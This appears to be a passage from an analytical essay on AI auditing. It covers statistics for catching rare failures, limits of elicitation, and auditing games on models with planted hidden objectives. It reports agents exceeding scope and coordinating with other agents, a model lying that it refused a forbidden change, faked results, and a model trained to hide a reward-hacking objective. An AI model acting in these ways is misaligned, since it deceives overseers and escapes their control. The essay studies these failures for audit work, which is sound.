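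The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because the study counted a pair only if the model did damage at least once in 8 runs. Eight runs miss a behaviour with a 5 per cent rate about two-thirds of the time. The study therefore left out many of the rarest failures, if there were any, which a single run is most likely to miss.

### One in a million

For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the formula gives about 3 million runs. At the leaderboard's average price of $1.84 a run, these would cost roughly $5.5 million. The behaviour would have a one-in-2,000 chance of appearing in an audit of 500 runs.

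Users reach such numbers very quickly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, users would send 3 million queries in under five minutes, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would turn up about a thousand times daily. (A query is usually much shorter than an agent's run, so agents do fewer jobs, in tests as well as in use.)

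A low failure rate per query is reassuring only when each failure does little harm. Among a billion answers, a thousand faked test reports may be tolerable, but a thousand sets of working instructions for a chemical weapon would not be.

### When more runs do not help

The July incident shows one way runs can fail to be independent. An agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted came mostly from one sustained line of activity. The ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence about how often the behaviour starts than ten independent cases would be, and the runs in the table are only a rough guide.

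Even when agents can't communicate, runs of the same task tend to resemble each other because they share the same instructions and quirks. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Khurdi estimated a correlation of about 0.21 across the held-out and frontier models. With 20 tasks and 16 runs each, the divisor would be about 4.2, so 320 runs would be equivalent to roughly 77 independent ones. If all 320 were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the overall rate of about 4 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. The correction is rough, but it shows why running 320 different tasks once each gives a better estimate of that rate than running 20 tasks 16 times each.

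AISI has built tools for both problems. It describes HiBayES as a statistical model that accounts for how runs are grouped, and optstop as a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. An auditor who uses any stopping rule should make sure a string of clean runs does not count as a stable estimate of zero.

A worse problem is that test inputs differ from real use. If the test never creates the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs, then *p* is zero in the test, and the chance of detection stays at zero however many runs the auditor buys. Suppose the coding agent fakes its results only when the scaffold cuts off long output. A thousand jobs with short output will give a very precise and useless answer. (Weak elicitation can hide a capability in the same way, and evaluation awareness can hide a tendency.)

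A test can also overstate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In July, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off safety filters. Some instructions also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. In the September simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. The 29.2 per cent rate therefore applies to that model in that test, and a company using the public version could see a very different rate.

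Choosing inputs carefully can therefore save more runs than any statistical refinement. Once AISI knew what to look for, it could build a simulation in which nine runs would probably reveal the behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide for testing, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

All of this assumes that someone notices the behaviour when it happens. In July, AISI's security monitoring gave the first warning when it picked up unusual network traffic, and staff went through all 122 runs only afterwards. If the scoring method recognises the behaviour with probability *d*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With a scorer that recognises half the cases, Sol would need 94 runs instead of 47. In Khurdi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs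 while reporting that it had refused. A grader who relied on the agent's own account would have marked all 12 as safe, and more runs would only have produced more apparent refusals.

### Forecasting from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, offer a partial way round the need for millions of runs. Besides recording whether a prompt gets a harmful answer, a test can measure the chance that it will, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A model may refuse two prompts in a test even though it would answer one harmfully once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Testers can calculate this probability from token probabilities if they specify the harmful answer word for word, or estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

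Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method therefore ignores the average prompt and looks at how the top of the range grows with the number of prompts. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
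3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. Under this assumption, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

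For example, take two invented figures: the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

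Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against larger subsets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72 per cent were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

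The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. The researchers varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The average error was 0.05 overall and 0.14 in cases where no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

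These results depend on the test prompts coming from the same source as the prompts in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the two differ, and people who want harmful answers will change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also made forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect longer extrapolations to work, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which they did not test because checking the forecast would be too expensive. The fit also uses only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate.

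The method is harder to apply to agents. Its cheap version needs token probabilities for one particular harmful answer, but an agent can fake its results or attack a bystander through countless sequences of steps, so auditors have to sample repeatedly instead. When Jones and colleagues did this for short answers, they took at least 100 samples per prompt. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 agent tasks would be 100,000 runs, more than four times as many as in Kapoor and colleagues' whole leaderboard, and if each run took 15 hours, this would be unaffordable at present prices. The method also requires a definition of the behaviour in advance, so it can't be used to forecast a failure nobody has thought of.

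Instead of sampling inputs, auditors can also search for ones that trigger bad behaviour, for instance with a program that rewrites a prompt until it does. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up prompts too strange to occur in practice, or find nothing because it tries the wrong prompts. They also suggest applying their forecasts after release, using real queries in place of the test set, so that developers can update the forecasts as evidence comes in.

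A developer with enough realistic tasks can catch some of the rare behaviour that a few test runs would miss. OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 18,000 on its rate. Most outside auditors could not afford enough runs to set a bound that low, yet a one-in-a-million behaviour would still have about a 95 per cent chance of never appearing in those runs.

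## Why light testing understates what a model can do

Repeating a test does not help if every run stops too early. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to take over a network will fail every time if the auditor cuts it off at 2 million.

A model that fails a test might pass with a different prompt, better tools or more computing power, so tests set only a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that tests cannot set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when a model has reached its best performance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, but their main example doesn't depend on that view. In the original results of CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited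 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent with several.

A model sometimes fails a test before it reaches the part that matters. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a site with industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so AISI warns in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. In May a newer checkpoint of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

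### Prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and safeguards

The cheapest way to raise the lower bound is to ask a better question. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics, people put some of them to older models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes one observer's report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. The extra cost was close to nothing, but nobody had known which question to ask. (Knowing that a problem has a solution is also a considerable hint.)

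Better scaffolds take engineering work, and they can greatly change a result. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds in September 2026. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

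Better elicitation does not always cost more to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at its maximum reasoning setting, for about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9 per cent at a lower reasoning setting, for $18,817, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

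The saving came from knowing how to run the model, and the developer usually knows that best. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history let GPT-5.6 Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same. An outside auditor who builds a generic scaffold may therefore spend more money and detect fewer of the model's capabilities.

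An auditor who wants to know whether Astra can solve the games should use its score of 99.9 per cent, but the fair figure for comparison with Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, is 62.7 per cent. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8 without mentioning the different scaffolds.

Safeguards also hide capabilities, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero whether or not it could have written one. Auditors therefore need a version without safety training or filters. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of the dangerous task. Both methods require the developer to trust outsiders with a model it would not release, and fine-tuning adds the cost of training examples and computing time.

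Barnett and Thiergart argue that these methods could give auditors an advantage over attackers, who have only the public version. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can then fine-tune the model too. Fine-tuning also needs training examples, so it works only for kinds of security flaw that people have already discovered. These arguments do not measure how much either method raises a score.

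### What a bigger token budget reveals

Most agent tests cap the tokens an agent may use, which keeps the tests affordable and comparable. The caps mattered little when agents soon got lost and wasted any extra tokens. AISI and the company Irregular tried much larger budgets on hacking tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that by about November 2025 agents had begun to benefit from the extra tokens. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

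About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On that pattern, the tenth doubling costs 512 times as much as the first for about the same gain. Runs at the 50-million cap were still fairly cheap, averaging $10 and never costing more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 exercises in AISI's hacking set would cost about $3,600 per model.

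McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other fields. They gave six models 398 tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. With five runs per model on each task in each condition, the design comes to 23,880 runs, more than Kapoor and colleagues' whole leaderboard.

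Repeated submissions improved results on all five sets of tasks, but larger budgets helped much more on some than on others. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the programming tasks by about 25 per cent, but every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

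The cap matters more for long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour's work, and by extrapolation they would need billions for a week's work. The scatter around this trend is wide, but the trend means that a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that auditors worry about most.

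AISI summarises a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap. An auditor who keeps last year's cap to make results comparable will therefore understate the newest model's ability the most.

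AISI still uses the low cap for some purposes. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, recent models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated, because the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours. The capped score is useful for following a trend, as long as readers don't take it for the most a model can do.

An auditor also needs to know when to stop spending. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for many purposes, though a government worried about a wealthy attacker would want to spend more.

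If the score stops rising over a wide range of budgets, the auditor has some evidence of a real limit. This is probably the best reply to Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper bounds, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But the evidence covers only the method the auditor tried. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score can also level off because of a timeout or poor handling of old messages. They deliberately used simple methods, so even their high-budget results are lower bounds.

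### Two Erdős problems or five

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published an unusually detailed record of how one model's results change with its budget. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult for a test. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allows one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

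GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Nearly every Astra attempt used up its $300 budget, so the whole run cost about $20,000.

Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these brought the total to five problems, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000.

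| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original cap would have stopped them all. The cheapest solutions to these three problems cost only $1,385 in total. Most of the other $200,000 or so went on 172 attempts at the 63 problems that Astra never solved. An auditor cannot know in advance which tasks a model will solve, and so has to pay for the failures too. The average cost per solved problem was about $10,000 on the fixed budget and about $44,000 across all attempts.

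The comparison shows that "Astra solved 3 per cent" and "Astra solved 7 per cent" can both be accurate reports about the same model on the same set of problems. It does not isolate the effect of budget, because Epoch also varied the scaffold and the number of tries.

Even five may understate what Astra can do in mathematics, since a model can find a valid argument and fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. So at least some of the problems that Astra failed were solvable, though this doesn't show that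 Astra itself could have solved them.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The limits of light testing matter more if dangerous abilities appear without warning, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether they do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted them.

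Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model must get every digit of a long sum right to earn a point. Its accuracy on each digit can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, or used enough test questions to detect very low success rates, the improvement looked much less sudden. They did not claim that real jumps never happen. Wei and colleagues had also noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps because some simple classification tasks showed them too.

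If an agent attempts a 32-step task, succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, and stops at the first failed step, it finishes the task with probability *p*³² and completes *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps on average.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Whole task completed | At least one completion in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19% | 88% |
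| 0.98 | 23 | 52% | Over 99.9% |

An auditor who makes ten runs and records only whether the model ever finishes would almost certainly report that the 0.80 model can't do the task, and very probably that the 0.95 model can. An auditor who counts steps sees 4, then 15, then 23, and so has some warning.

AISI's network range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. On a pass/fail test, the ability to take over this network was absent in Opus 4.6 and present in Mythos Preview, while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview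 finished 6 times out of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3.

The simple formula overestimates both April results. An average of 16 steps implies that the model finishes about 22 per cent of the time, and an average of 22 steps implies 46 per cent. Ten runs per model are too few for a firm conclusion, but the later steps may well be harder than the early ones. The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to retry a failed step.

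A cap of 10 million tokens would have made the jump look even sharper. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed, and the auditors could have distinguished them only by their step counts.

The results of 2025 and 2026 do not settle the dispute, and AISI didn't design its tests to settle it. On average, success rises smoothly with the token budget, which fits the view that progress is gradual. But AISI notes that this may be partly because each larger budget makes another set of longer tasks solvable. A smooth average can therefore include many tasks that go from never solved to sometimes solved. Pass/fail scoring also doesn't explain every surprise. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's earlier trend in time horizons, which is a continuous measure, and in May AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break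 or the start of a faster trend. Models also became able to use very large token budgets within a few generations, and auditors who ran only short tests would have missed this.

I think audits should record both pass/fail and partial-credit scores. Pass/fail scores measure whether an attack succeeded, which is what matters to a company whose network an agent attacks. But they give little warning, and by the time they rise, the next model may already complete most of its attempts.

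### How late an audit notices

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. The AI system's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, which rises as AI improves. The auditors have tests for every level, and the sensitivity *r*(*y*) is the rate at which the tests at level *y* detect danger if the system has reached that level.

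The auditors' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test has succeeded. This is a lower bound, because the mathematical model assumes that tests for levels above *y*ₜ always fail. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is:

**P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ**

Suppose the sensitivity is a constant *k*, and a developer has promised to act once the danger reaches a threshold *y\**. When the true level has passed the threshold by a distance *d*, the chance that the auditors still haven't noticed is e^(−*kd*). At one unit past the threshold, that chance is 14 per cent if *k* = 2 and 61 per cent if *k* = 0.5.

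The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, and with constant sensitivity it settles near −1/*k*. Insensitive tests with *k* = 0.5 would put the danger about two units too low on average. (Bova and colleagues describe the bias as positive, but their formula makes it negative, since the estimate falls below the truth.)

The lag is the time between the system crossing the threshold and the auditors detecting it. Bova and colleagues let the danger rise by one unit per time step and set the threshold at 5. They then compared tests that work equally well at every level with tests whose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody has paid for harder ones. All the numbers are illustrative. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

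| Tests | Average lag, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
| Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Sensitivity 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, but the auditors' record is much worse. Without good hard tests, auditors who don't catch a dangerous system soon after it crosses the threshold will probably never catch it, and the average lag leaves out the systems they miss. Auditors who judged themselves by how quickly they had spotted past dangers could therefore mistake a worse record for a better one.

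If auditors put all their money into hard tests, and so test well only above level 6, they eventually notice the crossing, but on average about one step later than with good tests throughout. Until then, they have little idea how fast the danger is growing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests well above it.

The calculation assumes that tests never produce false alarms, and it does not estimate how much harm follows from a given level of danger. Its single scale also cannot represent an attack that needs several abilities at once, such as hacking, long-term planning and deception. Most importantly, nobody knows the real values of *r*. Bova and colleagues examined published tests by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that they could not easily turn the results into sensitivities.

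Light elicitation also undermines the formula's assumption that failure on harder tests gives no information about whether the system will pass an easier one. Under that assumption, many weak tests add up to a good chance of detection. But a low token cap or a poor scaffold can make an agent fail all the long tasks together, and a model that deliberately underperforms could do the same. Twenty tests may then give little more chance of detection than one, and the real lag could be much longer than the formula gives.

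### Does heavy elicitation exaggerate the danger?

Some people object that auditors who do everything possible to make a model succeed measure a danger that hardly anyone will face. AISI's own account of The Last Ones gives this objection some support. The agents started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Bowley calculates in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that, at the prices and reliability of the time, a human expert would have done the same job faster, more cheaply and more reliably.

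The objection is right that a capability is not the same as a danger. Auditors who report that "the model can take over a company network" mislead their readers if they leave out either the absence of defenders or the cost. But testing less thoroughly doesn't fix this, because it replaces a high figure measured under known conditions with a low one whose error is unknown.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest using results from high budgets to show what well-resourced attackers could do, and results from low budgets to show what is within reach of everyone else. The low-budget results need not cost much extra, because auditors can record what the agent has achieved at 2.5 million tokens during a run of 50 million. However, an agent that knows its budget is small might approach the task differently.

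The cost objection also tends to become outdated as prices fall and models improve. Bowley's comparison concerned a model from April, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's harder Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168 a run. That is slightly more than the cost of an hour of an expert's time at the rate assumed in the budgets above.

How hard an auditor should try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities depends on whom the audit is meant to guard against. Barnett and Thiergart say that to rule out misuse, evaluators must be better at this than the attackers. They think this is feasible against amateurs but doubtful against states, whose skills are largely secret. A two-week audit with a generic scaffold might reasonably support a claim about misuse by amateurs, as long as the auditors state that limit.

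The problem is harder when a model acts on its own, because the danger then depends on how well the model can use its own abilities. It may find ways of using them that no evaluator thought to try, so even the most thorough elicitation could understate the danger.

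## What auditors find with more access: experiments on models with planted flaws

With more runs and better elicitation, auditors still observe only a model's behaviour. They could also examine its internal workings, or the data and code the developer used to make it. Both are expensive, and people in the field were arguing about whether audits need them before anyone had measured what they add.

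### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues think that a rigorous audit requires more than sending inputs and reading outputs. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they will rarely guess the odd phrase that triggers a backdoor. They also can't examine the parts of a product separately. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, the model may answer as soon as somebody removes the filter. The result also depends on which inputs the auditors choose. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

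Auditors with white-box access can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to guide a search for inputs that cause failures.

Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits from better access. Google claimed, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

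Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, and they see advantages in it over deeper access. The main one is that the evidence can be clearly attributed to the system. If a hiring program rejects a woman and accepts a man with the same CV, the auditor has watched the system do it, whereas a suspicious line of code may never affect a decision. The auditor also doesn't need to understand how the program works inside, so the same test still applies after the developer changes the training method. Black-box tests are cheap enough to repeat often, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and expose fewer trade secrets.

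Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that the tests may not give a court what it needs. In those cases they would add some grey-box access, such as token probabilities, or other information. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training pipeline, because a procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

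The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they cover different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools, where everybody knows in advance what to measure. Casper and colleagues worry more about failures that nobody has specified, for which an auditor has no ready-made list of inputs to try.

Cen and Alur also describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. She can miss a real fault or wrongly flag a sound system, and her threshold trades one error against the other. Deeper access should reduce both errors. If it only makes auditors more suspicious, they will catch more faults but also wrongly flag more sound models.

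When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what auditors should find, so they can count the flaws that auditors miss. If they also include models without a planted flaw, they can count false alarms. They call this exercise an auditing game.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. It used a weakness in chatbot training, part of which usually relies on a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judges. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

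Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that described all 52 mistakes as real, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five as a test, and the model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents describe them as earning high scores from reward models, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of earning such scores. At first its responses readily revealed this objective, so they also trained it to keep the objective secret.

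Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To be marked correct, a team had to name systematic errors in reward models as the cause and give the full list.

This standard is demanding, but a developer who knew only about the chocolate and trained the model to leave it out would have removed just one of its 52 bad habits.

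The teams got some hints from the model's answers alone. Chatting with it produced plenty of odd behaviour, but when they asked about the chocolate, the model replied vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of its answers, the rest sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

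The teams' success depended on access to the training data. Three teams found the small set of documents about reward models in it. They could then read off the list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject, and all three gave the correct answer. The fourth team, which Anthropic had not given any training data, failed.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes, which would be $225 of labour at the $150 an hour assumed in the budgets above. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of "features", each of which tends to activate for a recognisable concept. After giving the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, the researcher looked through the active features and found one that was most active on training documents about the mistakes of reward models.

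For this step the auditors needed the training data, which is outside-the-box access, but could have done without white-box access to the activations. Anthropic later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search engine that matches texts by meaning, and it found the documents just as well.

The autoencoder did better where the search failed. A search for texts similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But while the model writes that recipe, features about reward-model mistakes are active alongside the ones about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate. Neither the model's answers nor the training data alone could have provided this causal evidence.

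Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and chance could explain the result. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, so the missing data may not have been the fourth team's only disadvantage. In addition, a real fault may not come from a clearly defined set of documents.

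### An open copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same made-up documents but a simpler method for the later training. Their copy also exploited mistakes it had not practised exploiting, and after they trained it to hide its flaw, it almost never admitted the flaw to an automated interrogator.

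Two black-box methods that had worked on the original had success rates close to zero on the copy. Both ask the model to write something other than an assistant's reply, such as the user's next question. On Anthropic's original model, one method revealed something about the reward-model mistakes in 1.2 per cent of samples and the other in 11.4 per cent. By the formula for rare behaviour, an auditor would have needed about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a clue.

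This result is weaker than it looks for the first method, because the researchers took only 100 samples with each method. Even no hits in 100 samples would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent, so the first method may work as well on the copy as on the original. The second method did perform worse on the copy. The value of black-box questioning therefore depends on how thoroughly the model has been trained not to reveal its flaws, which the auditor of a real model doesn't know.

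The researchers also tried a standard sparse autoencoder. The one in the original game had been trained on data that included the made-up documents, which an outside auditor could not count on. One of the standard autoencoder's 20 most active features was active on the made-up documents and also when the model showed any of three planted behaviours: giving needless decimal places, recommending films and putting a country's population in brackets.

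But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature is mostly active on chemistry terms and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning might well have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### Three saboteurs that did not hide

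Both of those models had learned to keep a secret. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) studied an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They tested whether the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that openly sabotaged the company.

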